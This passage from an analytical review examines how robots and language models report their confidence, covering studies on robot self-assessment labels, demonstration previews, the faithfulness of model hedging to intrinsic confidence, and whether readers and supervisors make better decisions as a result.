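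| A 95% probability of losing at most 30% as much as random behaviour | A limit or confidence level that is too lax for the task | Missing features and a wrong view of the teacher |
| "Good confidence" | Very little without knowing the standard behind the label | The probability of failure and how bad a failure would be |
| "Should I cross the gravel here or take the path?" | The robot's choice in that case | Errors about which the robot is not uncertain |
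| A preview of its route to the door | Any visible fault in that route | Faults in situations the preview does not include |

Labels are easy to read but hard to interpret, because the same label can stand for different scores in different papers. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) converted a score between −1 and 1 into five labels from "very bad" to "very good". *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) used the same labels with different cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score four fifths of the way up the scale is "good" in the earlier paper and "very good" in the later one.

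Plans with very different risks can get the same confidence label, because the outcome formula in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* can give them the same score. With the 2022 cut-offs, a robot could report "good" confidence in a plan that usually fails.

When a robot asks its owner a question, the owner learns what it is unsure about and can settle the matter in a few words. But a robot that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. A preview of the robot's behaviour can expose an error that the robot cannot represent, because the owner judges the behaviour by their own standard. However, if the robot's representation lacks the relevant feature, the owner may see the fault and still be unable to correct it with more demonstrations.

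Previews also cover only a few situations. If a fault appears in runs from a tenth of the starting positions, five previews from random positions will all miss it 59% of the time.

### Teaching with and without previews

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) tested previews with 26 staff and students at an Australian university. Participants each taught a simulated robot to reach one of two goals in a grid. They were to demonstrate a route to the preferred goal if the robot had enough moves to reach it, and to the other goal if not. They gave five demonstrations per round, for up to ten rounds.

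Both groups saw a percentage for the robot's performance throughout the study. One group also watched five runs of the learned policy after every round, while the other saw such runs only at the end.

The five previews had the same proportion of successful and failed runs as the system found across the whole grid, with the number of failures rounded up. If a tenth of all runs failed, one preview would show a failure.

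After the first and last rounds, participants predicted the robot's next move in five situations and its final destination from five starting positions. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of five:

| Prediction | Number only | Number and previews |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Next move, after the last round | 3.31 | 4.00 |
| Destination, after the first round | 1.90 | 3.30 |
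| Destination, after the last round | 3.90 | 4.80 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Every participant with previews taught the robot to reach a goal from every position, and they needed fewer demonstrations than the group without previews. In that group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them never reached 100%. One participant gave up after the performance figure stopped changing. A participant with previews realised that the robot was having trouble when it started from the other side.

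People with previews did not rate their understanding of the robot higher, and they were more certain of their predictions on only one of four measures. A survey that asked only whether people felt they understood the robot would not have shown the benefit.

The destination results exclude six participants because of a data processing error. Most participants also rated their experience with robotics at 4 or more out of 7, so they may not represent ordinary owners.

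A more serious limit is that the performance figure counted a run as successful if it ended at any goal the participant had demonstrated, so a robot that always chose the wrong one of the two goals could have scored 100%. The previews used the same definition to select failures, so the selection would not have helped teachers notice this fault.

### Whether a model's wording matches its confidence

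Language models usually express uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" or "definitely". To test whether the wording is faithful to the model's own uncertainty, researchers compare two quantities. *Intrinsic confidence* is high if the model seldom contradicts its answer when someone asks the same question repeatedly. *Decisiveness* is how certain the answer sounds to a reader. For one answer with confidence $C$ and decisiveness $D$, the faithfulness score is

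$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Suppose a model gives 1961 as someone's birth year in six out of ten attempts, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the year flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.6. If it adds a "probably" that readers take to mean 60%, it scores 1.

Researchers combine these scores by grouping answers by confidence, averaging the scores in each group and then averaging the groups with equal weight (*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, 2025). A model that is usually confident therefore can't get a high score just by always sounding certain, because it would score 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 and interprets this as weak alignment between wording and confidence.

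A score of 0.7 is not enough to show that a model's hedges follow its confidence. Both papers give 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. But by the formula above, a model that attached the same moderate hedge to every answer would score 0.75, although readers could not tell from its wording which answers to doubt.

Models' internal activations seem to contain better information about their uncertainty than their statements do. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear predictor on a model's activations while the model answered questions, using prompts that did not mention confidence. The predictor's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got each question right. Adjusting the activations directly also raised or lowered the confidence the model stated. The model's ordinary text did not convey the information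 that the predictor found, so that information was lost between the first step and the second.

Faithful wording would not make the answers correct. A model that gives the same wrong birth year every time has high intrinsic confidence, so it gets a perfect faithfulness score for stating that year without hedging.

Listeners' interpretations add another source of error. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people differ widely in how much doubt they hear in the same hedge, and suggests treating a phrase as a range of probabilities instead of a single average. It also reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless researchers prompt the models explicitly or train them to do better.

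### What readers believe about an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them, in experiments with 301 participants. For each of 40 questions, participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects or short trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

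The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations, and readers separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the models' own confidence did:

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at judging the models' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers.

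In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. They assigned the wording regardless of the models' real confidence. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording and was lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure".

Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence in the answers but did not help them recognise wrong ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had 9 words and gave an answer and a hedge but no reasons. Readers' average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest.

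Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which a participant happened to see a cautious phrase with a low-confidence answer, a medium phrase with a medium-confidence answer, or an assured phrase with a high-confidence answer. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers better than estimates based on ordinary explanations.

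This is good evidence that people can use honest hedges, but no participant saw matched wording throughout. People who did might learn to rely on hedges more, and people who had seen many misleading hedges might ignore them. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may express their confidence differently, though readers are less likely to have changed.

The researchers offer two untested explanations for the models' assured tone. Training on human preferences may reward long, detailed explanations because people like them. A model that has committed to an answer may also produce text that supports it.

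### People who supervise robots

In a 2022 study, Conlon and colleagues tested how people use a robot's confidence report. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot through a grid containing obstacles, craters and debris. Craters ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abandon the task, and switch between driving modes at any time.

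Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence with one of the five labels. For some participants the label came from 100 simulations of the robot's plan, and for others the researchers chose it at random. Every participant also did some tasks without a report.

Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with none. The effect was small to moderate. The paper reports a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks implies about 0.15. The quality of the robot's driving had a larger effect, at 0.35.

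Participants also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so fewer failures do not necessarily mean better decisions. They began each task with a bonus of 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for abandoning the task, and 0.1 for each move by hand. If $q$ is the probability that the robot fails on its own, letting it drive left $5(1-q)$ points on average, while abandoning the task left 2. Abandoning was therefore the better of these two options only if $q$ was above 60%, and a participant who saw "bad confidence" could not tell whether it was.

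The label also referred to a standard that the participants had not chosen. The researchers counted any run with a reward of at least zero as desirable. Reaching the goal earned 100 and each move lost 1, so the robot could take up to 100 moves to reach the goal and still meet this standard. The researchers note that in practice the user would set the standard.

People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. They steered more by hand after "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot after the better labels, and this pattern held when the analysis included the random reports. People understood the labels, but the random ones gave them no reason to act.

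The study did not test whether simulation-based reports led to fewer failures than random ones. That comparison would have separated the value of accurate information from the effect of any warning that made people more careful. The simulation-based reports also may not always have been accurate. According to the paper, they came from simulations of the robot's planned policy, but for some participants the robot made random moves about half the time instead of following that policy.

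A larger study described in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* gave 255 online participants a simpler choice. They looked at maps for the doughnut delivery task and approved or cancelled each trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little if they cancelled. One group saw a report on the likely outcome, another saw a report on the quality of the truck's planner, a third saw both and a control group saw neither. The group that saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups.

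This is stronger evidence of better decisions than a fall in failures, because people could not complete more deliveries just by cancelling more often.

Reports can also become outdated. If debris falls on a route after a search-and-rescue robot has reported good confidence, its supervisor may keep relying on the old report. In the 2024 paper, Conlon and colleagues have the robot compare each observation with its predictions and issue a new report when an observation is unexpected enough. To measure how unexpected an outcome is, the robot adds up the probabilities of all less likely outcomes. If it expected to be straight ahead with a probability of 70%, to the left with 20% and to the right with 10%, finding itself on the left gives a value of 0.1. If the value is below a threshold set by the designer, the robot runs new simulations.

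The researchers tested this method on simulated and real robots and demonstrated it with a human supervisor, but they did not run a controlled study of whether the updates improve supervisors' decisions. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) also argue that such reports can help people who supervise uncrewed aircraft. They base this on tests of the software's accuracy and how much computation it needs.

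### Better decisions or only more trust

In both studies of supervisors, the reports improved results more clearly than they raised trust. Conlon and colleagues found no significant increase in people's ratings of the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). Both ratings rose by at least one standard deviation when the robot drove well. In the delivery study, people with both reports trusted the truck only slightly more. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* interprets this small increase as a sign that people had adjusted their expectations to a difficult task and were not simply reassured by seeing a report.

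That is plausible, but an average trust rating cannot confirm it. A good report should raise people's trust in a robot on tasks it can do and lower it on tasks it can't. If half the tasks are of each kind, the average may not change, even though people make much better decisions. Conlon and colleagues also point out that their questionnaire may have measured trust in the robot's driving rather than in its self-assessment. A better test would record whether people relied on the robot for each task and compare that with whether it would have succeeded.

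The longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues are the clearest case of communication that raised only people's confidence. Hedges matched to the model's confidence improved people's judgement of its answers, but not their decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. When the analysis included only matched wording, these answers were no more accurate, because participants had no better answer to replace a doubtful one.

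Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants departed from the model's answer 18% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those questions, well below its usual rate, so people had some sense of where it was weak. But their own answers to the same questions were right only 33% of the time. The effect on their overall accuracy was roughly

$$0.18 \times (0.33 - 0.39) \approx -0.01$$

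or a loss of one percentage point. If they had been able to consult a source that was right 80% of the time on those questions, the same pattern of doubt would have gained them about 7 points.

The supervisors in the robot studies did have alternatives. They could take the controls, cancel a trip or give up, which may explain why reports helped them while matched hedges did not help the people answering questions. A person teaching a robot also has an alternative, because they can give another demonstration. They can tell from a percentage that one is needed, but they also have to know where to give it, and the participants in the study by Gu and colleagues learned this more easily by watching the robot fail.
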